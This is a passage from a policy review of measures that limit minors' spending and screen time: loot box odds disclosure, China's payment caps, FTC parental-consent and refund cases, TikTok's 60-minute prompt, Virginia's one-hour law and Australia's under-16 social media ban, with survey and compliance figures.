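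Dutch consumer law still requires companies to disclose loot box odds, which the consumer regulator's guidelines treat as information a buyer needs. Yet Xiao and Park report that two-thirds of the Dutch games with loot boxes in an earlier study gave no odds. The Dutch advertising regulator has recently enforced the duty to publish them. After a complaint about *Rush Royale*, its publisher added a loot box notice and the odds before the regulator ruled.

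Taiwan has legally required companies to publish loot box odds since 1 January 2023. Xiao and Park's comparison of countries gives no compliance rate for Taiwan, so it does not show whether the law there is enough to make companies comply.

### Whether enforcement explains the differences

Some of the figures below come from four other studies that Xiao worked on. *What are the odds?* measured British compliance in 2021. Xiao, Henderson and colleagues studied China's disclosure law in *Gaming the system*. In *Beneath the label*, Xiao (2023) looked for the warning label that rating bodies in Europe and North America require. Xiao, Park, Newall and others compared adverts in the UK and South Korea.

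| Country and date | Requirement | Sample | Compliance | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | Odds for the loot box checked | 75 iPhone games | 64.0% | Apple's rule, not actively policed |
| UK, January and July 2024 | Odds for at least one loot box | 83 and 81 iPhone games | 59.0%, then 63.0% | Industry rules, no sanctions |
| UK, January and July 2024 | Odds for every loot box found | 83 and 81 iPhone games | 13.3%, then 8.6% | Industry rules, no sanctions |
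| UK, January and July 2024 | Notice in the App Store | 83 and 81 iPhone games | 9.6%, then 23.5% | Industry rules, no sanctions |
| UK, July 2024 | Parental consent | 70 to 80 iPhone games | 0% to 12.5% | Industry rules, no sanctions |
| Netherlands, 2024 | Odds | Top-earning iPhone games | About a third | Consumer law, rarely enforced |
| South Korea, March–April 2024 | Odds for the loot box checked | 90 iPhone games | 84.4% | Law with active monitoring |
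| South Korea, March–April 2024 | Odds for each item | 90 iPhone games | 60.0% | Law with active monitoring |
| China, about 2020 | Odds | Top-earning iPhone games | Nearly all | Law |
| Google Play store, published 2023 | Loot box label | Popular games with loot boxes | 29% | Rating bodies |
| UK, published 2025 | Prominent notice in adverts | Adverts in Meta's public records | 2.4% | Advertising self-regulation |
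| South Korea, published 2025 | Prominent notice in adverts | Adverts in Meta's public records | 4.2% | Law with strict penalties |

The gap between 84.4% in South Korea and 8.6% in the UK is misleading because the Korean study checked only the first loot box in each game, while the British one required odds for every box found in an hour. The closest British equivalents are the rates of 59% to 64%, which still leave South Korea about 20 percentage points ahead.

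Xiao and Park collected their data in the first weeks after the law took effect, before the regulator could have dealt with many cases. Companies may have complied because they expected enforcement, or because they had already published odds for years under the voluntary scheme. Nobody outside the industry had measured South Korean compliance just before the law, so it is not clear how much the law raised it.

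Other differences between the countries could explain part of the gap. Many top games in South Korea come from Korean companies, which a Korean regulator can reach easily, and KoreaGameDesk reports that foreign games accounted for 60% of violations. Korean players had also held mass protests about false odds, so a company that hid its odds risked losing customers. Simulated casino games made up 24% of the top-earning games in the Dutch study but only 4% in the Korean one. If the Dutch study counted bets in these games as loot boxes, that may have lowered its compliance rate.

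Relying on law alone is still risky. Dutch companies had a legal duty to publish odds, but fewer did so than in the UK, where the duty came from Apple and the industry. South Korea imposes strict penalties for leaving the loot box notice out of adverts and the UK does not, but hardly any adverts in either country gave a prominent notice. Severe penalties evidently do little if companies do not expect anyone to check.

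In China, nearly all the games studied published their loot box odds somewhere, but most made them hard to find. Later research found that odds were often missing for smaller loot boxes.

The best evidence that enforcement matters comes from within the UK, where all games faced the same rules. Of the 68 games in the July sample that researchers had examined before, 27.9% disclosed that they sold loot boxes, compared with none of the 13 they examined for the first time. Xiao had complained to advertising regulators in the UK, Ireland and the Netherlands about some of the previously examined games, and several companies made changes before any ruling. Adding a notice takes a few minutes, so effort was not the obstacle. Companies seem to have acted when somebody reported their game to an authority. Reporting a game takes little effort, but in these cases a volunteer did it, one game at a time.

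### Whether disclosure changes what players spend

There is little evidence on whether publishing odds changes spending. Xiao and Park describe a survey of Chinese players in which the large majority of those who had seen the odds said their purchases did not change. About 20% said they spent less, and about 10% said they spent more. These answers are self-reported, and they do not show whether total spending rose or fell, because a few heavy spenders can affect the total more than many small ones.

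Disclosing the odds probably has a small effect, because a player has to find the odds, understand them and work out the likely cost. Electronic Arts' football app told British players that their chance of getting certain rewards was "<1%", while South Korean law required the company to give a more exact figure of 0.045%. A player who reads "<1%" as roughly 1% would expect a 63% chance of getting the reward within 100 packs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.045% the chance is about 4%, and a player would need to open around 2,200 packs on average. The exact number is much more useful, but most 12-year-olds could not do this calculation, and Xiao and Park found no published research on whether players understand loot box odds at all.

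Publishing odds could also increase spending. A player who learns that a rare character is guaranteed after 90 purchases has a number to aim for, and someone who has already made 70 may feel that stopping would waste the money spent.

The change from "<1%" to 0.045% would make a good test. A researcher with the company's sales records could compare spending on the packs in South Korea, before and after the exact odds appeared, with spending on the same packs in countries where players still saw "<1%". Governments that require disclosure could also require companies to share such data, as Xiao and Park recommend. Without it, probability disclosure is best seen as a rule about honest selling, because it has not yet been shown to protect children from overspending.

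### Rules that single out minors

Some governments have limited minors' access instead of relying on them to read the odds. The case for these limits has become somewhat stronger. Xiao and Park cite recent studies that followed young people and found that those who bought loot boxes were more likely to gamble six months later, and spent more when they did. This fits the idea that loot boxes lead to gambling, although impulsive teenagers may simply start with loot boxes because children can buy them more easily than they can gamble.

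The United States has no federal loot box law. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, settled with Cognosphere, the publisher of *Genshin Impact*, which trades as HoYoverse. The commission had accused the company of misleading players, including children, about the odds and real cost of winning rare rewards. The company agreed to pay US$20 million and to stop selling loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent. It must also publish the odds and let players buy loot boxes directly with real money, as well as through game currency. A parent who approves a direct purchase can see what the child is buying. The settlement binds only this company. Xiao and Park knew of no other American case about loot boxes, and they did not measure whether the company has complied.

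Brazil went further with Law 15,211 of September 2025, a child-protection law for digital services. It bans loot boxes in games that are aimed at children and adolescents or that they are likely to use, taking account of the game's age rating. The law took effect in March 2026, and companies risk fines of up to 10% of their Brazilian revenue, with a maximum of 50 million reais per violation. This is a much more serious threat than South Korea's 20 million won, but none of the studies in the table covers Brazil, so there is no Brazilian rate to compare with theirs. A company can comply either by removing loot boxes or by making the game adults-only. If many choose the second option, Brazilian children will lose access to whole games, as young Koreans did with Minecraft, and those who lie about their age will still encounter loot boxes.

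Australia regulates loot boxes through age ratings. Since September 2024, new games with paid loot boxes have been rated at least M, which is not recommended for children under 15. Games with simulated gambling are rated R18+, which legally restricts them to adults. The M rating is only advice, so a 12-year-old can still buy an M-rated game, and most games rated before the change keep their old rating. The studies in the table do not cover Australia either.

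Since June 2026, the European rating body PEGI has rated newly submitted games with paid random items at least 16. According to MediaWrites, a law firm's blog, games with time-limited offers are rated at least 12, or 7 if spending is off until a parent turns it on. Unlike a warning label, that exception gives companies a reason to change a game's design. In October the British authority that applies PEGI's ratings began re-rating older download-only games. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling*, a minister said the government supports strict enforcement of the new ratings.

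Some games with loot boxes may not get the new PEGI rating in app stores. Many stores use an automated system that relies on companies to declare their loot boxes. Under the earlier labelling rule, this system left 71% of popular games with loot boxes on Google Play without the label until Xiao reported them. Apple's App Store has used its own ratings instead. In July 2024, it rated 34 of the UK's top-earning games as suitable from age 4, and 22 of those sold loot boxes. Where a store does apply the new PEGI rating, it will mainly affect children whose parents have set an age limit on their device.

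The European Commission's proposed ban on selling loot boxes to under-18s would replace advice with a legal duty. It would also ban selling minors items that give paying players an advantage, and would require games to show what their currency costs in real money. Petrov says the main uncertainty is how many games would count as aimed at minors. If the final law covers only games with an obvious child audience, many of the top-earning phone games could fall outside it. If it covers any game that minors play, most of those top-earning games would have to drop loot boxes or find out how old their players are. No game in Xiao and Lund's samples did more to find out players' ages than ask them.

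## Spending caps, parental consent and refunds

Spending caps, parental consent rules and refund rules limit what minors pay, whatever they are buying, whereas loot box rules govern what a game may sell. Consent rules make a company ask an adult before charging them, and refund rules let the family recover the money afterwards. China has capped minors' payments since 2019, while the main American cases concern companies that charged parents without properly asking them.

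### China's caps

The 2019 notice on minors' gaming hours set these amounts, according to the English translation by AppInChina (2019), a company that publishes foreign games in China:

| Age | Most per payment | Most per month |
|---|---|---|
| Under 8 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 8 to 15 | 50 yuan (US$7) | 200 yuan (US$28) |
| 16 and 17 | 100 yuan (US$14) | 400 yuan (US$56) |

AppInChina's *Clarifications on "Notice on Preventing Minors from Addiction to Online Games"* translates the regulator's explanation that the age bands mainly follow China's civil law on who can make a binding purchase. Children under 8 cannot, while older children can make purchases that suit their age. The amounts therefore reflect a legal judgement about what suits a child rather than evidence about how much spending does harm.

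China's spending caps for minors are high enough to leave ordinary spending alone, so they mostly prevent large bills. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) reports a survey that included 90 people who had paid for loot boxes in the past year. The median buyer spent £20 a month, about the same as China's limit for under-16s. The mean was over £45, because a few people spent far more.

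The limit applies to each game company separately, so a 15-year-old who plays games from five companies can legally spend 1,000 yuan a month (about US$140). A child who plays on a parent's account avoids the cap. Tencent therefore asks for a face scan before some larger payments on adult accounts. This is less intrusive than scanning people while they play, because most players rarely or never pay.

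Large bills continued after the 2019 notice. Yicai's *China Issues Draft of First Rules Governing In-Game Spending by Minors* reports that the Internet Society of China, an industry body, later drafted rules with the same spending limits. Yicai says minors' spending is still "a big issue" and cites a keyword search that turned up more than 26,000 complaints. The industry body probably would not have repeated the limits if every company were applying them.

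### The fall in Tencent's sales to minors

Tencent reported that minors spent 73% less in its Chinese games in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. Spending caps are unlikely to explain the fall, because the same caps applied in both quarters. Between those quarters, the government cut minors' playing time to about three hours a week and Tencent began scanning faces at night. Some of the fall may also come from children switching to a parent's account.

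Minors' playing time fell even more than their spending, by 88%. For each hour they played, their spending therefore changed by a factor of

(1 − 0.73) ÷ (1 − 0.88) = 0.27 ÷ 0.12 = 2.25.

Minors were spending more than twice as much per hour as before. This may be because the children who kept playing were the keenest, or because a child can buy a new costume for a character in a minute, even under a strict time limit. The time limits reduced spending much less than they reduced play, so a government worried about how much minors spend cannot rely on time limits alone.

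The loss was small for Tencent. Minors accounted for 6% of its receipts from online games in China in December 2020, according to S&P Global (2021), and for 1.5% a year later. A company that earns most of its money from children would have much more reason to resist a cap or apply it loosely.

No study appears to have measured the effect of the caps alone. They took effect on the same day as the 90-minute limit, so comparing spending before and after November 2019 could not separate the two. But the monthly cap doubles on a player's 16th birthday, while the permitted hours stay the same until 18. A researcher with a game company's records could therefore compare players a few weeks under 16 with those a few weeks over. If spending jumps at 16, the lower cap had been holding it down. If it does not, either few children were near the limit or those who wanted to spend more were already using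 an adult's account. *Regulating Loot Boxes as Gambling*, a legal study that criticises voluntary spending limits and recommends a legal minimum standard, also calls for companies to publish the spending data needed for such tests.

### A simulated ban and a simulated cap

The most detailed comparison of a spending cap with a loot box ban is a simulation. *What Makes Players Pay* (2024), by Tomomichi Amano of Harvard Business School and Andrey Simonov of Columbia Business School, used the complete records of a free Japanese puzzle game for phones, which ran from 2015 to 2019. The game had 2.5 million players and 173 increasingly difficult stages. Players could open loot boxes to collect characters that made the stages easier to win, paying with coins earned by playing or bought with real money.

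Loot boxes brought in 96% of the game's revenue, and 1.5% of the players supplied 90% of it. These 37,294 heavy spenders bought an average of about 316 coins each, or between $190 and $380 worth over the life of the game at 60 cents to $1.20 a coin. One player bought almost 50,000 coins, which would have cost about $30,000 even at the lowest price.

Amano and Simonov studied why people open loot boxes. Players may want characters that help them win, or they may enjoy the thrill of opening the box. Because the boxes give out characters at random, the researchers could compare what similar players did after a lucky box and after an unlucky one. Ordinary players who received a rare, useful character then played much more, while heavy spenders who already had good characters barely changed their behaviour.

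The researchers then built a model in which a player repeatedly chooses between playing a stage, opening one loot box or a pack of eleven, and quitting for good. They used the records to estimate how much each group valued each choice. Almost 90% of the value of loot boxes to ordinary players came from help with the game, while 97% of the value to heavy spenders came from the opening itself. About a third of heavy spenders' value came from momentum, meaning that a player who had just opened one box was more eager to open another.

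Ordinary players and heavy spenders may differ less than these figures suggest. Heavy spenders play more in the later stages, where new characters hardly help anyone. At the start of the game, one or two boxes raise a player's chance of winning a stage by a percentage point, but near the end it takes 50 or 60. At stage 50, the thrill accounts for 93% of the value of loot boxes for ordinary players and 96% for heavy spenders. The groups differ more clearly in how much they enjoy loot boxes overall. In the model, a heavy spender enjoys them about 90 times as much as an ordinary player.

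Amano and Simonov used these estimates to simulate several rules. The caps in the table are lifetime limits for each player. Every figure is a percentage of its level in the real game. The researchers estimated enjoyment from the choices players made.

| Rule | Enjoyment of playing, all players | Heavy spenders' enjoyment of loot boxes | Company's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loot boxes | 77% | 0% | 0% |
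| No paid loot boxes | 98% | About 50% | 0% |
| $100 cap | About 100% | 84% | 24% |
| $300 cap | About 100% | 98% | 62% |
| $500 cap | About 100% | 99.9% | 87% |

Amano and Simonov favour caps over removing every loot box, which spoils the game for ordinary players by denying them the characters they need to progress. None of the ordinary players in the simulation reached even the $100 cap. Heavy spenders who reached a cap could keep opening boxes with coins they had earned, and spending beyond the first few hundred dollars had given them almost no extra enjoyment. With a cap, the company also keeps enough revenue to justify making the game.

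The ban in the first row is stricter than Belgium's, which still allows loot boxes that players open with earned coins. The second row is the closest match to Belgium's ban, and there enjoyment of the game falls by only about 2%. The main arguments for a cap over a Belgian ban are therefore the company's revenue and heavy spenders' enjoyment of opening boxes. The simulated company also has nothing to sell in place of paid loot boxes, whereas a real one could sell characters directly.

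It is debatable whether preserving heavy spenders' enjoyment should count in a cap's favour. The researchers warn that their estimates of this enjoyment include spending that people cannot control and do not measure welfare. In a set of comments titled *Discussion*, Ibnat (2024), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), calls the help with the game a benefit and the thrill an injury. On that view, a $500 cap that preserves 99.9% of heavy spenders' enjoyment also preserves nearly all of the harm and only limits how much they spend.

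The simulated players also do not know that a cap exists until they hit it. Real players might ration themselves as the limit approached, or might treat it as an approved amount to spend. Ibnat questions this part of the model and asks for research on how behaviour differs by age, which the Japanese records do not include. The game had almost no social side, so the model leaves out the wish to show off a rare character to friends, which may matter more to a 13-year-old than winning a stage. The simulated players also cannot spend their money on another game instead.

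The study is good evidence that a cap can remove most of the excess from one game's revenue without spoiling the game for ordinary players. It does not show what cap a government should set for children. The simulated caps are also stricter than they look next to China's, since a Chinese 15-year-old who spends the monthly maximum in one company's games passes $300 in 11 months.

A cap can also be part of the loot box itself. Xiao and Newall (2022), in *Probability disclosures are not enough*, propose "exhaustible" loot boxes, which give players every possible reward once they have spent a set amount. If a box holds 20 rewards and each £2 opening removes one, a player can spend at most £40 on it. This limit needs no age check, and it still works when a child plays on a parent's account. But a company could release a new box every week, so Xiao and Newall would also limit the number of boxes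 in a game. A player who has 18 of the 20 rewards may also feel a strong pull to buy the last two.

### How game currencies hide prices

Most games with loot boxes sell them for a game currency, which makes it hard to see what a box costs. In the Japanese game, one box normally cost five coins. Coins were cheaper in larger bundles, so five coins could cost from about $3 to $6. A player who bought a common bundle of 12 coins for $8.10 could open two boxes and had two coins left over, which had cost $1.35 and were useless until the player earned or bought more. More than 90% of all the coins in the game came from playing, so paying players often mixed free coins with bought ones.

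*Genshin Impact* has more layers of currency. According to the law firm Reed Smith, players buy Genesis Crystals with real money, exchange them for Primogems, and exchange those for the tokens that open a loot box. Players can also earn Primogems by playing. The FTC alleged that the repeated exchanges and odd denominations misled players about what they were spending, and that some children had spent hundreds or thousands of dollars to win the rarest characters. Its settlement with the publisher therefore requires the publisher to give a price in real money and disclose the exchange rates.

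China's cap limits the yuan a child pays into a game, so a confusing in-game currency does not let the child pay more than the law allows. But a child can save the currency from several months of permitted payments and spend it all in one night. If a Chinese game gave bulk discounts like the Japanese one, the limit of 50 yuan per payment would restrict children to the small bundles, so they might spend less in total than adults but pay more per coin.

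In-game currencies weaken limits more when families set those limits themselves. A parent who agrees to £10 a month has to notice when the child has used it up, but the game shows a balance of 1,340 gems. A cap that works only at the official shop would also miss payments made elsewhere. Some of the Belgian pupils who got round the loot box ban bought from outside websites.

### The American cases on parental consent

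Between 2014 and 2023 the FTC took four companies to task for charging parents for purchases that children had made without permission:

| Company | How children could buy | Repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | One password entry allowed unlimited purchases for 15 minutes | At least $32.5 million |
| Google | No password at first, later a 30-minute window | At least $19 million |
| Amazon | From 2012, a password only for charges of $20 or more | More than $70 million in charges eligible for refunds |
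| Epic Games | No parental consent needed in *Fortnite* | $245 million |

The FTC alleged that Apple never told parents about the 15 minutes and often asked for a password inside a children's app without explaining that entering it would complete a purchase. Single items cost up to $99.99, and one mother reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in an app called *Tap Pet Hotel*. Google's system was even looser. According to the FTC (2014), children could at first buy things just by tapping pop-up boxes, and some did not realise they were spending their parents' money. Google's staff called these purchases "friendly fraud" and "family fraud", and the company sent parents who wanted refunds to the app's developer first.

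Both companies settled in 2014 and agreed to get express, informed consent before charging. They may still ask a parent to approve future purchases in advance, but the parent must be able to withdraw that approval at any time. The companies could therefore keep the 15-minute window, as long as the parent knew about it. This is a sensible compromise, because an adult who buys several things in a row does not want to type a password each time. One of the four commissioners voted against the Apple settlement.

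Amazon fought the case. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert (2017), the company began to require a password for every first purchase inside an app on its Kindle Fire tablets in May 2013, and refined the prompt in June 2014. But the oldest tablets no longer received software updates, so children could still spend up to $1 at a time on them without a password. In April 2016 a federal court found that Amazon had broken the law. Benton Institute's *FTC, Amazon to Withdraw Appeals, Paving Way for Consumer Refunds* reports that the court refused to forbid similar conduct in future. Amazon had to repay families but, unlike Apple and Google, was not ordered to change its system.

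In a case that went beyond passwords, the FTC said that Epic Games used confusing buttons in *Fortnite* that led players of all ages to buy things with a single press, and that it locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card company. The final order requires Epic to get affirmative consent for charges and forbids it to lock accounts over disputes. Parents have a strong reason not to dispute a $50 charge if their child would lose years of *Fortnite* purchases, so the ban on locking accounts may have mattered as much to families as the consent rule.

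A consent rule does not cap spending, so a parent who approves every purchase can run up a bill of any size. A password prompt also does not help parents who have never heard of loot boxes, and a consent rule does not stop a game from pressuring children to ask. GamesRadar+'s *€100 million Fortnite lawsuit claims Epic put "pressure" on minors* reports a separate case against Epic that alleges such pressure.

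The companies' rules on passwords are much better than they were in 2011, but nobody appears to have published figures on whether unauthorised purchases fell. Apple and Google could easily show whether they did by comparing the number of refund requests from parents before and after they changed their systems in 2014.

### Refunds and the problem of proof

A refund rule matters most when the cap or the consent check has failed. But the company keeps the money unless a parent notices the charge, knows about the refund and asks in time. If a company took $100 in unauthorised payments and parents reclaimed $30, it would still gain $70 from its weak checks.

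The Apple and Google settlements dealt with this by setting a minimum total for refunds. Each company had to give the FTC any part of the minimum it had not refunded within 12 months, so making refunds hard to get could not reduce what it paid below that amount. In Amazon's case, the FTC estimated the unauthorised charges at $86 million and asked for a lump sum of $26.5 million. Fortune (2016) reports that the judge ordered a year-long claims process instead, so the total depended on how many parents replied. The FTC announced that families could claim until 28 May 2018 for charges going back to November 2011.

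Refunds from Epic also took time. The FTC (2025) sent 629,344 payments worth more than $72 million (about $114 each on average) in December 2024, the year after the settlement, and another 969,173 worth $126 million (about $130 each) in June 2025. The payments went to players of all ages who had made unwanted purchases, so these figures do not show how much children had spent. *Fortnite rolls out refunds worth $126 million, and you could be next* (Pocket Tactics, 2025) reports that, according to the claims website, more payments were expected in 2026.

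China gives parents a general right to a refund. In May 2020 the Supreme People's Court told lower courts to support parents who seek refunds when a child, without permission, has spent more than is appropriate for their age on online games or tips to livestreamers. This guidance follows the same law on capacity as the spending caps. Parents must still show that the child made the payment.

Spending caps make it harder to prove that a child made a disputed purchase. They largely prevent a child who plays under their own name from running up a large bill with one company, so most large disputed bills should come from adult accounts, where the parent is recorded as the buyer. The parent might point to payments made during working hours or to the child's messages in the game, but the company can reply that the parent lent the child the account, or that an adult is inventing a child to get a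 refund on a purchase they regret. Requiring strict proof will turn away honest families, but requiring too little will reward false claims. A face scan at the time of payment would give both sides much better evidence, unless the parent passed it for the child.

The same problem arises wherever families share a way to pay. *Halifax Parents Hoping To Reverse Nine-Year-Old's $20,000 Roblox Bill* (Kotzer, 2026) describes a Canadian family whose child ran up the bill through a shared Apple Pay account. Roblox has refused to refund it. A monthly limit on the shared account would have stopped most of the spending without Roblox or Apple needing to know who was using the phone.

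## Time limits and age bans on social media

Social media is mostly free to use, so companies and governments have limited minors' time and access instead of their spending. The limits vary greatly in strength. After an hour, TikTok shows teenagers a prompt that they can dismiss. A Virginia law would cut under-16s off after an hour a day unless a parent agreed to more. Australia bans under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms. Australia's ban has probably had the largest effect of the three, but most under-16s there still use the platforms.

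### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for minors in March 2023, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. Teenagers who reach the limit can enter a passcode and keep watching, according to KEYT, an American broadcaster. Parents can also set a daily limit of between 40 minutes and two hours.

Journalists revealed how little the prompt did when they published sealed parts of Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok. Louisville Public Media (2024) reports that in a TikTok experiment, teenagers' average time on the app fell 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. If the prompt had stopped everyone at an hour, the average could not have exceeded 60 minutes. According to the lawsuit, TikTok had expected, and was willing to accept, a much larger fall, but did not redesign the tool.

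OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that TikTok judged the tool by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. KEYT quotes a project manager who wrote that the "goal is not to reduce the time spent". TikTok said in a statement quoted by The Blaze that the complaint takes misleading quotes and outdated documents out of context. That may be a fair objection to the use of the project manager's quote, but it is a much weaker answer to a measured result.

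The prompt may help some teenagers even if its average effect is small. If one in 20 stopped half an hour earlier because of the prompt and the rest ignored it, average use would fall by 1.5 minutes. But those who stopped would probably be the ones who found stopping easy, and a passcode that the user already knows does little to help with compulsive use.

### Virginia's one-hour default

Virginia's SB 854 requires platforms to use "commercially reasonable methods" to find out which users are under 16 and to limit them to one hour a day on each service, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). Users under 16 need a parent's consent to raise or remove the limit. Platforms face civil penalties of up to $7,500 per violation (DLA Piper, 2026).

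Virginia's default would cover children whose parents have never heard of it, unlike South Korea's parental-choice system. Parents who disagreed with the limit could opt out openly, which China's gaming limits do not allow.

Virginia's one-hour limit applies to each service separately, so a child can spend more than an hour a day on social media. In eSafety's survey, Australian children who used social media on school days reported an average of 2 hours 9 minutes a day. A child who split that time evenly between three apps would never reach Virginia's limit. The law also exempts platforms devoted mainly to news, sports, entertainment, shopping or games, so a teenager who had used up an hour on Instagram could spend the rest of the evening gaming.

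The effect on families is unknown because a court blocked the law eight weeks after it was due to start. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, YouTube and Reddit, sued in November 2025. On 27 February 2026 Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles barred the state from enforcing the law against NetChoice's members. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* reports that she ruled on First Amendment grounds. She found that Virginia cannot "block minors' access to constitutionally protected speech" and leave parents to lift the block, and that the age checks would impede adults' access to speech.

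Virginia's *Opening Brief* (2026), filed in its appeal, presents the limit as a way for parents to control their children's use. Jay Jones, the state's attorney general, argues that the law targets addiction and creates only incidental hurdles to speech. He compares the age check to proving one's age before buying alcohol, but the comparison is weak because there is no constitutional right to buy alcohol. His better argument is that the law does not stop a teenager from seeing any particular post. The exemptions weaken this argument too, because watching a documentary would count toward the one-hour limit on a social media platform but not on an exempt entertainment site. American courts are generally stricter with laws that treat speech differently according to its content.

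Virginia appealed in March, according to NetChoice's timeline of the case. A federal appeals panel then voted 2–1 to keep the block in place during the appeal. The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies, so TikTok could make its own limit as strict as it liked.

### The regulator's figures for Australia

Australia's minimum age covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, but not messaging services or online games. Parents cannot consent to an exception. Children and parents face no penalty for breaking the rule, but a platform that fails to take reasonable steps to enforce it risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million). In June 2026 the government said it would double that maximum, according to The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids' social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026).

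Platforms told the regulator, eSafety, that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and more than 300,000 others by early March. eSafety warns that these figures don't show how many children lost access, because many children had several accounts and some accounts were no longer in use.

In January and February eSafety surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15. The share who said their child had an account on at least one of the platforms fell 18 points, from 49.7% before the ban to 31.3% after it. A second survey, of children themselves, showed a fall of only 10 points a few weeks later. The children in that survey were slightly older, which may explain part of the difference. Some parents may also have wrongly assumed that their children's accounts were gone.

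Families closed many of the accounts themselves. Among parents whose child had lost an account, 44% said the platform had closed it, 36% said the child had, and 27% said a parent had. The law therefore had some effect even where the platform did not close the account.

eSafety's survey of children also shows how each child's access changed:

| Change over the first three months | Share of all children |
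|---|---|
| Had an account before and after | 37% |
| Lost all accounts but still used a restricted platform | 10% |
| Lost all accounts and stopped using the platforms | 3% |
| Had no account before but had one after | 5% |
| Used the platforms without an account before and after | 20% |
| Did not use the platforms before or after | 7% |

The remaining children gave unclear answers or followed other patterns. About 13% of children lost all their accounts, but only 3% lost their accounts and stopped using the platforms. Watching without an account may still be an improvement, because a platform has less data on a viewer who is not logged in and fewer ways to draw them back. One child aged 10 to 12 told eSafety that viewing as a guest was "limited". But about three in five children used social media at least daily both before and after the ban.

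The share of children who used messaging services every day rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share who played online games every day rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. Their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. Girls used messaging more often and social media as often as before, while boys said they used social media less often.

Children's reports of their sleep quality, self-esteem, wellbeing and psychological distress did not change, nor did their reports of problematic use, such as going without food or sleep to stay online. The one improvement parents reported was that their children seemed less bothered when they couldn't go online. Little change was likely, because so few children had left the platforms.

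### Independent studies of the Australian ban

The main surveys appear to disagree about how many children still use the platforms, partly because they asked different questions:

| Survey | Group | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator: eSafety, parents | Ages 8–15 | Child has an account | 49.7% before, 31.3% after |
| Regulator: eSafety, children | Ages 10–15 | Has an account | 52.4% before, 42.1% after |
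| Regulator: eSafety, children | Ages 10–15 | Used a platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% before, 81.5% after |
| Independent: Barnes and colleagues | Ages 12–15 | Used a platform in the past week | More than 85% after |
| Independent: Bursztyn and colleagues | Ages 14–15 | Used a platform in the past week | 63.8% after |
| Independent: Molly Rose Foundation | Ages 12–15 who had accounts before | Still has an active account | 61% after |

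Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the ban and 408 of them again three months after it began. They used a regression discontinuity design to test the ban's effect, comparing teenagers just under 16 with teenagers just over 16. The two groups should be alike in almost everything except whether the ban applies to them, so a sudden jump in social media use at 16 would probably be due to the ban.

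The researchers found no clear jump in daily use at age 16, but their test could have missed all but an enormous one. The estimated gap was 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval running from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. Only 87 teenagers were close enough to 16 to be included in that estimate. The researchers had planned the study to detect a difference as large as 90% versus 45%. The design also tests the ban where it is probably weakest, because teenagers a few months short of 16 can easily pass a selfie check and many of their classmates are already 16.

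The study's simpler figures suggest that the ban did something. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. A difference-in-differences calculation gives

(69 − 78) − (89 − 80) = −18 percentage points.

This is a large effect, but the researchers did not plan or run this comparison. The older group had only 100 members, and nothing in the ban explains why their use should have risen. One earlier survey is also not enough to check for parallel trends. Among 12- and 13-year-olds, daily use barely changed (51% to 49%).

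Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April 2026. In the past week, 63.8% of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a banned platform, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would have matched the older one without the ban, the ban kept about 27% of potential users away (1 − 63.8 ÷ 87.1). The estimate falls to about 21% if the comparison group is Australian 16-year-olds alone, 81% of whom used the platforms, and rises to 35% if it is Americans aged 14 and 15.

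The researchers also asked the question in a way that hid each person's answer but still revealed the overall share. This gave almost the same result, 64.5%, which suggests that few teenagers lied about their use. It is unclear why Barnes and colleagues found a much higher figure, but they recruited partly through social media adverts aimed at parents, which may have attracted families who use social media more than most.

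The Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity that supports restrictions, found in a poll that 61% of 12- to 15-year-olds who had held accounts still had an active one. Reason (2026) reports that 70% of the children still using restricted sites told the foundation that getting round the ban was easy. The poll is only partly independent of the evidence from Bursztyn and colleagues, because the foundation worked with the same youth survey panel.

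Most teenagers who stayed online did not need sophisticated workarounds. In the survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 64% of 14- and 15-year-olds had not had an account removed. The researchers also asked about workarounds that teenagers had used or seen others use. Common answers were lying about their age when a platform asked (57%), giving a false birthdate at sign-up (44%) and using a relative's account (42%). The 30% figure for VPNs is probably that high because the question included other people's methods. Barnes and colleagues asked under-16s about their own behaviour and found that only 2% to 3% used a VPN or proxy server, while 15% to 19% used a fake account.

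### Why friends matter to a ban

Social media is useful to teenagers mainly because other teenagers are there. Of the teenagers still using the platforms, 42% told Bursztyn and colleagues that they continued because their friends did, and 27% mentioned a fear of missing out. Among 14- and 15-year-olds who thought more of their closest friends still used banned platforms, 81% used them too, compared with 37% of the others. These figures do not prove that friends influence each other's use, since teenagers also choose friends who are like them.

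In a second survey, of 328 teenagers, those covered by the ban said that, on average, 68% of their peers would have to stop using social media before they would stop themselves. They believed that about 30% had stopped. The researchers conclude that compliance with the ban will probably fall. If 27% of teenagers are staying off social media, but fewer than 27% are willing to stay off when only that many do, some will return. With fewer peers staying off, more will then return, until the share staying off settles at about 15%.

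This forecast relies on teenagers' guesses about what they would do in a situation they have never experienced. It also assumes enforcement does not improve. Two of the researchers hold shares in NOMO, a company that makes digital wellness tools, but the company had no role in the study.

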